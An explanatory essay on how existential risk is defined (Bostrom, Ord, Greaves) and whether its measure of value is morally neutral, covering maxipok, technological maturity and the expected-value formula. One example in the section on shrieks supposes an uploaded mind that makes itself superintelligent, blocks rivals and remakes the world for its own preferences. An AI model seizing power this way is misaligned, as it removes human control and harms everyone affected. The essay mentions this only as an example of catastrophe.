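# Existential risk as a category, and whether humanity's survival or potential is a neutral measure of value

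## What is an existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out prematurely or permanently lose most of what its future could have held. Philosophers and risk researchers apply the term to dangers that have almost nothing in common physically, including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, badly designed artificial intelligence and a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. They group these dangers together because each could leave humanity with no way to recover.

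Existential risk concerns humanity as a whole, so it looks like a category that people of any moral outlook could share. Whether they can depends a good deal on the wording of the definition, which has changed twice.

### Three definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He revised the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) to a risk that threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic loss of its "potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord gave the shortest of the three definitions in *The Precipice* (2020), describing existential risks as those that "threaten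 the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

The 2013 definition added the word "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only through the heat death of the universe. Bostrom had said in 2002 that such an ending should not count if humanity had by then realised a good part of its potential, and in 2013 he moved this condition into the definition. He also added the word "desirable". The 2002 definition mentioned only potential, and desirability appeared later in the paper, in the description of one class of catastrophe. From 2013 on, anyone who applies the full definition needs some idea of which developments are desirable.

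Ord's definition does not mention extinction separately. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that this would be redundant, because extinction already destroys humanity's potential. She considers the later two definitions essentially equivalent. Ord still requires the loss to be permanent, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's longer phrase, so both authors include possible successors to *Homo sapiens*. He does not specify exactly how much potential must be lost. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the vocabulary by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his gloss that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Greaves is probably right that the two authors have the same events in mind. But Ord omits the word "desirable", so the value judgement that Bostrom spelled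 out is only implicit in "potential", and a reader can easily miss it.

An existential *risk* is the chance of an existential *catastrophe*, but writers often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis cites a paper on pandemics that gave each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". The figure is presumably the chance of causing an existential catastrophe, since any global pandemic carries at least some small risk of extinction. A risk in Bostrom's sense also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time.

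Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) show why this matters by imagining a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. An extinction-only definition would count the eruption as the catastrophe, but most of the damage was done by the takeover, after which it was only a matter of time before something wiped humanity out. Bostrom's definition counts the takeover as the catastrophe, as most people who worry about such regimes would want.

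### The grid and the four classes

In 2002, Bostrom arrived at the category by sorting risks on a grid. One axis is how many people a risk affects (one person, a local group, or all of humankind and its successors), and the other is how badly it affects them (endurably or terminally). Among the endurable risks, a stolen car is personal, a recession in one country is local, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global. Among the terminal risks, a fatal car crash is personal, genocide is local, and the global ones are existential risks. Probability can be added as a third dimension.

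The 2013 grid is finer. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, where "crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Scope runs from personal through local, global and trans-generational (numerous generations) to pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Existential risks are those that are at least crushing and at least pan-generational. Bostrom adds in a note that both axes could extend further, to a "cosmic" scope, meaning the loss of the potential for intelligent life across our part of the universe, and to a "hellish" severity worse than death, but he does not explore either.

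Extinction fits slightly oddly on this grid, because the future generations it "affects" never exist and so have no quality of life for it to reduce. Its place in the top corner will seem natural to someone who counts their absence as a loss, but someone who doesn't will see that the placement depends on that assumption.

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, according to whether and how humanity reaches *technological maturity*. He defines technological maturity as having capabilities that give close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The next section examines this standard.

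| Class (2013) | What happens | Example | Forerunner (2002) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Someone releases an engineered virus with long latency and very high mortality, and nobody survives | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technological change for good | Crunch |
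| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds, and nobody is left to enjoy the wealth | Shriek, and some whimpers |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation destroys a flourishing one | Other whimpers |

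The older names, which play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang, do not correspond exactly to the newer ones. In 2002, a crunch was a permanent failure to develop into "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and greater abilities. The 2013 version replaced posthumanity with technological maturity. The 2002 whimpers fall into two of the 2013 categories. One example was a slow slide in which competition weeds out everything people value, and processes of that kind now come under flawed realisation, as a good start that could not last. The other example, conquest by aliens, now comes under subsequent ruination.

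In the table, a future is "dismally" flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised, and "irremediably" flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards. A flawed realisation therefore need not involve misery. Bostrom's examples include a future full of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient of a maximally valuable future. He accepts that identifying a flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires a value judgement, but he thinks the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive.

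Ord instead classifies existential catastrophes by their lasting outcome: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but has "little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). On his account too, an existential catastrophe need not look catastrophic. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, permanently remaining in that state would qualify, for example through an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, because the child suffers no immediate harm but loses a great deal over a lifetime.

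*Global catastrophic risks* are a much wider group than existential risks. Convergence Analysis quotes Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's loose definition of them as risks that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted for a decade would easily meet that definition. Both would be horrible, but Bostrom counts them as endurable in his technical sense because humanity could eventually recover. Ord likewise excludes "new dark ages" that end. Permanence matters more to the distinction than the number of deaths, so a regime that killed nobody could be an existential catastrophe if it could never fall, while a war that killed billions might not be one.

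### Terms from ethics, and the maxipok rule

Judging how bad an event in this category would be requires an *axiology*, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, because the category alone does not settle the question. Two kinds matter most here. *Totalism* holds that the value of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

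Suppose that everyone now alive decided to have no children and lived a long, contented life. If future lives would have been worth living, a totalist thinks this outcome is worse than humanity continuing, and that the loss equals the total welfare of everyone who would have lived. On the person-affecting view, people who never exist are not worse off for it, because there is no one to be worse off, so anything bad about the outcome must be bad for people already alive.

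*Expected value* is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, so a 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten lives. Bostrom uses it to show what is at stake in extinction. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ further human lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, then has an expected value of 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. This is his most conservative figure, and it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers.

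The result depends heavily on how we value future lives. Bostrom's calculation assumes that the life of someone who doesn't yet exist counts as much as the life of someone who does. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same 10⁻⁸ cut in the risk of sudden extinction would save about eighty lives in expectation. Many ordinary public health programmes save more.

*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what we should do now. Barrett and Schmidt set out the standard case for it in *Longtermist political philosophy*. The case starts from the premise that people in the far future matter morally, and that their welfare does not count for less merely because it comes later. Longtermists usually add that future people may vastly outnumber those alive today and that present choices can affect how their lives go. Preventing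 existential catastrophe is the most obvious way to act on this view, but people who are not longtermists can also want to prevent one, since it could kill everyone now living.

Bostrom derived a rule of thumb, *maxipok*, from the size of the stakes. It tells people who act out of impersonal concern for humankind to "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He does not treat the rule as absolute, since there are other moral ends. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the principle of choosing the action whose worst case is least bad. Nobody can bring existential risk down to zero, so the worst case of every action includes extinction, and a follower of maximin ought to enjoy the present as if extinction were imminent. Maxipok avoids this implication because it considers how probable the catastrophe is. However, it ignores differences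 in value among the futures that avoid catastrophe, and this omission is central to the later dispute over the rule.

### Three things that "neutral" could mean

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the dominant approach to existential risk builds a particular morality into its definition. They say that it measures catastrophe by lost value and that this measure presupposes utilitarianism (roughly, that we should bring about the greatest sum of welfare), transhumanism (that humans should use technology to transcend their present nature) and longtermism. They also argue that most people do not share these values. Judging this criticism requires knowing what a neutral definition would achieve. There are at least three possible standards of neutrality, and the following sections apply all of them.

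People with different values might agree on which events count as existential catastrophes. Agreement is easy for an asteroid that kills everyone, but much harder for Ord's dystopias, which include worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion. A devout follower of that religion could see such a world as the fulfillment of humanity's potential.

They might also agree that the events in the category are bad, though Bostrom does not make this true by definition. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, but grants that some would be relatively benign according to some theories of value. Greaves mentions a view on which humans harm other species so much that humanity's early extinction would be an improvement.

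They might also agree that *preventing these events comes first*. This is a much stronger claim, since a person can think extinction would be terrible and still hold that duties to people in poverty today are more pressing. Bostrom believes many moral outlooks support reducing existential risk, but he expects the priority they give it to vary substantially.

A definition can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If "existential catastrophe" meant only the death of all humans, people could agree fairly well on what counts but still disagree about how bad it is. If it meant any event that destroys most of the value of the future, nearly everyone would agree that such an event is bad, because the definition guarantees it, but they would disagree about which events qualify. Greaves describes this choice and does not find either definition clearly better for discussion between people with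 different moral views. Neither definition would settle priority. Two people could agree that extinction is an existential catastrophe and that it would be dreadful, but still disagree about whether slightly reducing its probability is worth a hundred million lives or eighty.

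## What value judgements does Bostrom's own text make?

Near the start of his 2013 paper, Bostrom lists the assumption behind his figure of a hundred million lives, along with several others. He is also open about the value judgements that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require. His choice of technological maturity as a standard involves a further judgement, which is easier to miss because the standard's definition contains no moral words.

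### The stated assumptions

Bostrom starts from the idea that a risk is a prospect that somebody evaluates negatively, so nobody can say how serious a risk is without some standard of evaluation. One option is the preferences of a particular decision maker, which would suit an adviser working for that person. He chooses an ethical standard instead, because he wants to know what society's priorities ought to be. He does not try to settle which moral theory is correct. He adopts a simplified version of "one important class of normative theories", with these assumptions:

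- The lives of persons usually have significant positive value.
- Value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
- If two lives are equally good and equally long, it makes no difference when they occur.
- It also makes no difference whether a life already exists or will exist only as a result of future choices.

Anyone who thinks extra lives matter less once there are already a great many will reject the second assumption, and an economist who discounts future welfare merely because it is later will reject the third. The fourth conflicts with person-affecting views. Bostrom says he could relax the assumptions. He can describe extinction or stagnation without them, but he needs them to say how much humanity would lose.

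His estimates of that loss rise steeply with the technology he allows for. The table converts life-years into lives at a hundred years each.

| Future population | Life-years | Lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Mostly minds running on computers, throughout the reachable universe | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

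For the second row, Bostrom supposes that one planet per thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. For the third, he supposes that efficient computers draw on the energy of the stars. He calls both figures lower bounds. He also expresses the third as 10⁷¹ computational operations, which doesn't fit his other numbers. He assumes that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, so 10⁷¹ operations would give only about 3 × 10⁴⁶ years of experience. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, since either number is vastly larger than the figure for Earth alone.

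Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that every year of delay in developing advanced technology and settling space means that fewer good lives are lived. But he concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed and maximise the probability that humanity eventually settles space at all.

### From posthumanity to technological maturity

The 2002 paper shows a clear preference for technology in its second class of existential risk, the crunch, which is a permanent failure to become posthuman. Bostrom wrote that this could happen if a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement took over the world and stopped progress for good, or if civilisation collapsed after using up the coal and oil it would need to rebuild. He also included "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult, even though nobody in that case does anything wrong or loses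 anything they ever had.

He concluded from this that humanity would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster without technology, since failing to develop a technological civilisation is itself such a disaster, and that we should therefore not blame technology for creating large existential risks. As he acknowledged, this follows only because of how he had defined the terms. The argument gives someone who believes that humanity would be better off without advanced technology no reason to reconsider.

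Bostrom was more cautious about shrieks, in which humanity becomes posthuman but achieves only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". He conceded that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, though he thought some would qualify on most reasonable interpretations. In one of these, a human mind copied onto a computer makes itself superintelligent, prevents anyone else from doing the same, and remakes the world to suit its selfish preferences.

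Bostrom also gave an example that shows how much depends on the word "desirable". If a posthuman future is desirable largely because the people alive today get to take part in it, then he would have to count even a smooth transition eighty years from now as a shriek, because nearly all of those people would have died by then (he set aside breakthroughs in life extension and the freezing of bodies for later revival). On the same view, the 150,000 deaths around the world each day were already part of a possible existential disaster. He left open whether to accept the view.

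In 2013, by contrast, Bostrom described a delay of several million years as "brief". The two delays are not quite the same, since the later paper concerns how soon a civilisation gets onto a course that makes good use of cosmic resources. Still, the gap between eighty years and several million comes mainly from whose lives count. The simplified framework gives no special weight to people who are already alive, so it hardly matters that they will not live to see the result.

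Replacing posthumanity with technological maturity removed some of the earlier paper's commitments. A civilisation can now succeed without enhancing its members, so long as it could. The standard also depends on what is feasible, which seems to resolve the problem of technological arrest. If a technology is beyond humanity's reach, it is not part of the feasible maximum, and humanity can mature without it.

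Becoming posthuman is no longer the test, but the two standards remain close in other ways, because the capabilities that mark a mature civilisation are largely the ones that would make posthumanity possible. Bostrom's examples of these capabilities include self-replicating probes for settling space, enhancement of human biology, computer emulations of whole brains, and artificial minds that are both sentient and superintelligent. He adds that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

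### Extinction without the assumption that life is good

Bostrom also reversed his position on whether extinction has to be bad to count as an existential disaster. In 2002 he considered the possibility that everyone might become "illuminated" and either commit suicide together or stop having children, as supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hope. In Greek myth, Silenus told King Midas that it was better not to exist, and Schopenhauer argued a similar view. If they were right, Bostrom wrote, this kind of extinction should not count as an existential disaster. Only a *mistaken* collective suicide would. He said that the definition of a bang, his name for sudden extinction, implicitly assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing.

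The 2013 paper drops this assumption, so it can count even a benign premature extinction as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom writes that the concept alone does not imply that an existential catastrophe is bad or that we ought to reduce the risk of one. One existential catastrophe might be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. For example, if a plague wiped out humanity just before an unbreakable tyranny would have begun torturing everyone for millions of years, it would still be an existential catastrophe on his definition, even though it spared people something much worse.

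The reversal lets a follower of Schopenhauer and a utilitarian agree that an event belongs in the extinction class without first agreeing on whether life is worth living. But it also means that calling the event a "catastrophe" no longer settles whether it was bad. Bostrom begins by saying that a risk is something negatively evaluated and later says that an existential catastrophe might be good, which is slightly awkward. The most natural way to reconcile these claims is to treat "existential catastrophe" as a technical term for events that are bad on the simplified moral framework and usually bad on others.

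Even the extinction class depends on a standard that people might dispute. Bostrom defines "premature" as "before reaching technological maturity", so an extinction would be premature even after a billion years if humanity had not reached that point. If humanity reached it within five centuries and then died out, its extinction would fall outside this class, though it could still count as subsequent ruination. The two classes that Bostrom calls descriptive, extinction and permanent stagnation, together cover every future in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, whether it dies out first or survives.

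### A billion contented years

Bostrom's classification would count some long and happy futures as existential catastrophes. In one such future, a billion people at a time live on Earth, healthy, peaceful and glad to be alive, for the billion years until the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, with technology somewhat better than ours but never close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom calls this plateauing, a subtype of permanent stagnation, which he classes as an existential catastrophe. He took the billion habitable years from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had cited them to show how much humanity would lose by destroying itself, but in this future humanity gets all of those years.

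This is because the contented Earth would contain about 10¹⁶ lives, while a mature civilisation could have 10⁵² or more, so it would achieve only one part in 10³⁶ of what was possible. If humanity died out tomorrow, it would achieve none of it, but measured against 10⁵² lives, the difference between that and a billion happy years is negligible. Leaving out minds on computers changes the ratio to one part in 10¹⁶, which makes little practical difference. Doubting the estimate also changes little, because even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵² is right, the expected number of lives is still at least 10⁵⁰.

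The classification also affects what maxipok recommends, because under that rule an outcome is "OK" only if it avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose we had to choose between a guaranteed contented Earth and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a flourishing mature civilisation. The guarantee gives no chance of an OK outcome and the gamble gives 1 per cent, so maxipok favours the gamble. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and nobody will face a choice this simple, but many people who understood the rule would be appalled by this result.

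Bostrom's descriptions of severity fit the case of the contented population badly. In 2002, he called a risk terminal if it killed people or drastically reduced their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". The contented population already lives that sort of life. In 2013, the corresponding category was "crushing" severity, which includes a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. He said that all four classes of existential risk involve crushing severity. But nobody on the contented Earth is worse off than people are today. Their quality of life is drastically reduced only in comparison with what a mature civilisation could have offered.

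Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the difficulty to Bostrom's definition, which compares us with the "most optimistic potential we could reach". Missing out on an enormous gain therefore counts as a catastrophe, although we usually think of catastrophes as things that happen. Greaves similarly points out that one might regard settling space as enormously good without regarding the failure to settle it as a catastrophe, because that failure is not an event. She allows that something that made settlement much less likely could still qualify. On this view, the contented Earth would be an existential catastrophe only if a particular event, such as a takeover by an unremovable government, had closed off the alternatives.

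### Is a descriptive standard neutral?

Bostrom is right that one can apply his test for stagnation without making a moral judgement. An engineer with enough information could determine whether a civilisation had come close to the maximum feasible productivity and control over nature.

Bostrom chose technological maturity as the test because of what he thinks it makes possible. He says that losing the chance of maturity is at first sight an enormous loss because mature technology could produce outcomes of great value, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He adds that it would let humanity gather far more resources and use them far more efficiently "for the creation of value".

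A poverty line works similarly. It might be a certain number of dollars a day, which anyone can check, but whoever set it believed that people below it lack something important. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty can agree that he falls below the line without agreeing that anything has gone wrong. Likewise, the people of the contented Earth could agree that they had permanently stagnated in Bostrom's sense and see no reason to regret it.

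Greaves describes a general procedure for replacing some of the evaluative language in a definition with descriptive terms that seem to pick out the important cases. Choosing those terms requires one's own beliefs about values and facts, so someone with different beliefs may find that the new definition no longer matches the old one. This seems to happen with technological maturity. For someone who accepts the simplified framework, "never reaches maturity" and "loses nearly all its value" will describe almost the same futures. Someone who thinks a billion good years on Earth would be a magnificent history for one species will think the two descriptions differ greatly.

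Bostrom's division between descriptive and normative classes does not reliably show where people will disagree. One of his examples is a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. Calling this a flawed realisation requires a value judgement, but almost everyone would make the same one. Classifying the contented Earth requires no value judgement, yet calling it a catastrophe is far more controversial.

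*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, uses this disagreement to argue for separating extinction from stagnation. It argues that technological maturity matters because it allows the greatest number of conscious beings to have good lives, which is a goal in few moral theories apart from total utilitarianism and its close relatives. A later amendment separates collapse from plateauing, since a much wider range of theories would treat collapse as bad. This distinction is useful because a collapse would be terrible for the people who lived through it, while a plateau might be quite pleasant.

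The post probably ties maturity too closely to a large population. Bostrom notes that advanced technology could also give individuals extremely long lives, which matters even on a person-affecting view. People alive today might have a strong interest in reaching maturity if it came soon enough to save them from ageing, as in his 2002 example of the eighty-year delay. But if maturity were a thousand years away in any case, they would lose nothing if humanity never reached it.

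Other critics object to the whole direction of progress. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, complains that no facts could settle the meaning of "potential" in the 2002 definition, and observes that an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would fulfil its potential by going back to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by something like Bhutan's Gross National Happiness, on which the contented Earth could score very well. Technological maturity answers part of Torres's complaint because it is a clearer standard, but an anarcho-primitivist can still disagree with it. Cremer and Kemp go further and call Bostrom's definitions "techno-utopian".

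### The case for the standard, and the rocket

One reply on Bostrom's behalf is that maturity requires only that the capabilities be available. Bostrom says that a civilisation need not use its technologies, or even have built them all, as long as it could develop and deploy them quickly and easily if it chose to. A peaceful agrarian society with that ability would not have stagnated.

This helps answer the charge that he wants to force a high-tech way of life on everyone, but it doesn't fully resolve the case of the contented Earth. If its people were technologically mature and still chose to remain a billion in number, they would be realising a tiny part of the available value under the simplified framework. Their future could then be a flawed realisation, at least once it was too late to change course. The case would move from a class Bostrom calls descriptive to one he admits is normative.

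A stronger reply is that stagnation threatens survival. Bostrom mentions that a stagnant humanity might die out when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and he argues that once humanity has many self-sustaining space colonies, no disaster on a single planet could kill everyone. Someone who cared only about how long humanity lasted, and not how large it grew, would therefore have good reason to want the ability to settle space. Bostrom also doubts that a civilisation could stay at an intermediate level of development indefinitely, because the longer the period, the more likely it is either to advance to maturity or to collapse and perhaps go extinct. If he is right, a billion calm years are improbable, and people who aim for them will probably get something worse.

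That is a good reason to be wary of stagnation in practice. However, it makes maturity valuable as a means to survival, so it doesn't apply to a case where humanity is already assumed to survive for a billion years. It also has to be weighed against the danger of the technologies themselves. Bostrom thinks that most existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, especially new technology, so pursuing maturity for the sake of safety means developing the kind of technology he considers most dangerous.

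The remaining reply is that capability serves many different aims. With more knowledge and resources, people could cure diseases, make art, pursue science or protect the natural world. Bostrom suggests that a mature civilisation that failed to help suffering wild animals might count as a flawed realisation, if helping them is an important value. He also argues for keeping options open, because our present understanding of value may be confused. This broadens the standard's appeal considerably, though it appeals less to people who think some powers are better not to have, such as those who object to any fundamental alteration of human nature. Bostrom acknowledges that such changes are contested.

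Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket. A rocket is in a fairly sustainable state on its launch pad or drifting through space, but not in mid-air, where its engines are burning fuel that will soon run out. Using less fuel, just enough to hover, would keep it in one place for longer, but it would then crash. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity, even though this makes its condition less sustainable for a while. Bostrom thinks humanity is in mid-air and should look for a sustainable *trajectory* rather than simply try to prolong its present state. By this he means a trajectory with a high probability of reaching a technological maturity that is not dismally and irremediably flawed. He does not conclude that faster progress is always safer, and he says there is no known way to find the best course.

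The rocket analogy illustrates well how trying to stand still could be dangerous. It is less helpful for judging whether the contented Earth would be a failure. It excludes a soft landing, in which humanity gives up its most dangerous technologies and settles into a stable life. Whether that is possible is an empirical question. Also, a rocket that stays on the launch pad has failed because somebody built it to fly, but people disagree about whether humanity has any comparable purpose.

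## What does "potential" mean, and can it be lost?

Bostrom and Ord both describe an existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, but neither says exactly what potential is. Bostrom leaves the term unexplained, and Ord writes, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, that he is making "a deliberate choice not to define" precisely how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. This vagueness matters when humanity survives in a terrible state and still has some chance of recovering, though not when an asteroid kills everyone.

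Greaves works through the alternatives in a 2024 paper in *The Monist*. She uses extinction as a benchmark, defining an existential catastrophe as any event roughly as bad as humanity's premature extinction, or worse. Applying this definition requires judging how bad an event is, which is difficult when its effects stretch across the whole future.

### Helping someone across the road

On the simplest definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. It includes the welfare of animals that humans affect, but not the welfare of aliens that humans never affect.

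Under this definition, nobody could be certain at the time whether an event was an existential catastrophe. Suppose a regime armed with advanced AI takes over the world and looks sure to last. If it unexpectedly falls after ten years, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe, even if it was reasonable to call it one. This is awkward but tolerable, because people could still say that the takeover was *probably* an existential catastrophe, and they would still have strong reason to prevent similar takeovers.

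More strangely, this definition can count a trivial act as an existential catastrophe. Suppose someone helps a pedestrian across the road. This delays them both by a few seconds, which slightly changes whom they meet and when, and eventually which children people conceive. A century later, someone who would otherwise never have existed sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the pedestrian brought about an enormous loss of value, so it meets the definition.

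Greaves calls this only "arguably a little strange". It gives nobody a reason to stop helping pedestrians, because refusing to help could just as easily lead to a dictatorship in some other unforeseeable way. Still, it seems more natural to say that the act was harmless in itself and happened to cause a catastrophe.

One way to get that result is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself. The Boxing Day tsunami was a catastrophe partly because the deaths it caused were part of it. But this rule would exclude the central cases, extinction and permanent dictatorship, because most of the loss from them comes in the long future that follows. A more promising way is to count only losses that follow fairly predictably from an event, but once predictability matters, it is simpler to ask how much the event worsens humanity's *prospects*.

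### Three readings of potential

Potential also seems to be about prospects. On one natural reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. Potential in this sense can shrink but never grow, because a future that has become impossible stays impossible. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party where they would have met the love of their life, and so perhaps loses that shared future for good.

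Taken literally, this reading makes potential almost impossible to lose. Physics allows an extremely small probability that a random quantum fluctuation would reassemble humanity atom by atom after extinction, so even extinction would leave the best possible future unchanged. We could count only realistic possibilities, but whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability, so we would no longer be simply dividing futures into possible and impossible ones.

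In Greaves's main counterexample, *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. If humanity's potential is the best future still possible, the takeover hasn't reduced it, because that future is as good as it was before.

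Cotton-Barratt and Ord used a similar case in 2015 to show a gap in Bostrom's definition. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the category leaves out the kind of event it was meant to cover. But if it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss of potential was not permanent. They concluded that potential comes in degrees, and proposed that an event should count as an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value".

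To illustrate the difference, suppose extinction is worth 0, a free and flourishing future 100, and a future under the regime 2. Before the takeover, there is an 80 per cent chance of the free future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction, so the expected value is 80. Afterwards, there is a 1 per cent chance of the free future and a 99 per cent chance of a future under the regime, so the expected value falls to 2.98, a loss of about 96 per cent.

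Ord also mentions a third reading, in which potential means the expected value of the future *if humanity acts as well as it can*. This is closer to how we ordinarily use the word. A gifted child who will probably never practise the piano still has musical potential, because the word refers to what she could do if she worked at it.

Greaves rejects this reading because people fear many of these scenarios on the expectation that humanity won't act well. The dictators are part of humanity, and the best thing they could do is give up power. If we assume everyone does the best thing, the dictatorship ends and the takeover no longer counts as a catastrophe. The table assumes that ideal conduct would give a 95 per cent chance of the free future both before and after the takeover.

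| What "potential" means | Before the takeover | After the takeover | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the best future still possible | 100 | 100 | None |
| Expected value | 80 | 2.98 | 96 per cent |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | 95 | 95 | None |

Someone who favors the third reading could ask what the regime's subjects, not its rulers, could achieve at their best. The takeover would then count as a catastrophe, but a population's drift into dictatorship through its own apathy would not, since at its best that population would have resisted.

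Defining potential as expected value blurs Convergence Analysis's distinction between an existential catastrophe and a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Under this definition, a humanity that is certain to waste its opportunities has already lost its potential. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, but it probably isn't a serious problem for deciding which events to worry about. Greaves thinks that definitions based on potential, properly understood, are equivalent to ones based on expected value, and that dropping the word from the official definition would be less confusing.

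### Greaves's formula

In words, an event is an existential catastrophe if the expected value it removes is more than a large fraction of what immediate, painless extinction would remove. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

where E(now) is the expected value of the future on present evidence, E(C) is its expected value if C occurs, E(X) is its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out, and α is the large fraction. The formula is meant for cases in which extinction would be a great loss.

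In the example, the takeover removes 80 − 2.98 = 77.02, and extinction would remove 80. If α is 90 per cent, the threshold is 72, so the takeover qualifies. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary because the ordinary concept of an existential catastrophe is similarly vague.

The choice of threshold can still decide particular cases. If life under the regime were worth 10 instead of 2, the expected value after the takeover would be 10.9, a loss of 86 per cent. This would be an existential catastrophe at a 50 per cent threshold but not at a 90 per cent one. Ord informally describes such a catastrophe as leaving very little potential, which suggests a high threshold, but it isn't clear whether 14 per cent is "very little".

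The comparison with extinction keeps irrelevant value out of the calculation. Suppose there are distant aliens whose happiness is worth 1,000 whatever humans do. The takeover then reduces the expected value of the whole universe by only about 7 per cent, from 1,080 to 1,002.98. But extinction would reduce it to 1,000, so the takeover still removes 96 per cent of what extinction would. The 2015 definition mentioned only "expected value", and Greaves added that it must be the expected value of humanity's future.

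Because the threshold is a fraction of the remaining expected value, a later and much smaller loss can also qualify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if a totalitarian regime takes over and the hope of escape later vanishes, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes. In the numerical example, however, losing that hope reduces expected value by only about a third, from 2.98 to 2. To meet even a 50 per cent threshold, life under the regime would have to be worth so little that the slim hope of escape made up most of the remaining value. If that life were worth 0.5, for instance, losing the hope would remove two-thirds of what was left. But in absolute terms this would still be a loss of about 1 point, compared with more than 77 for the takeover.

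Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be *permanent*. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. She suggests excluding such cases because they are unrealistic, and because the real dangers would depress welfare for the rest of humanity's existence.

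This seems to bring back the problem of the escape hatch, since a dictatorship that might fall is not certain to be permanent. The best way to avoid the problem is to apply "permanent" to the drop in expected welfare. After the takeover, expected welfare is lower at every future date than it would have been, because at every date the regime will probably still be in power. A later escape would not change what it was reasonable to expect at the time of the takeover.

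### When bad news is not a catastrophe

An event can lower the expected value of the future by making the future worse or by revealing that it was already going to be bad. If astronomers discover a comet on course to hit the Earth, our estimate of humanity's prospects will fall sharply, even though the comet was already coming. Readers raised this problem in *existential risk and existential hope definitions*, an online discussion of the 2015 report. One pointed out that if bad news counted as a catastrophe, we could keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks.

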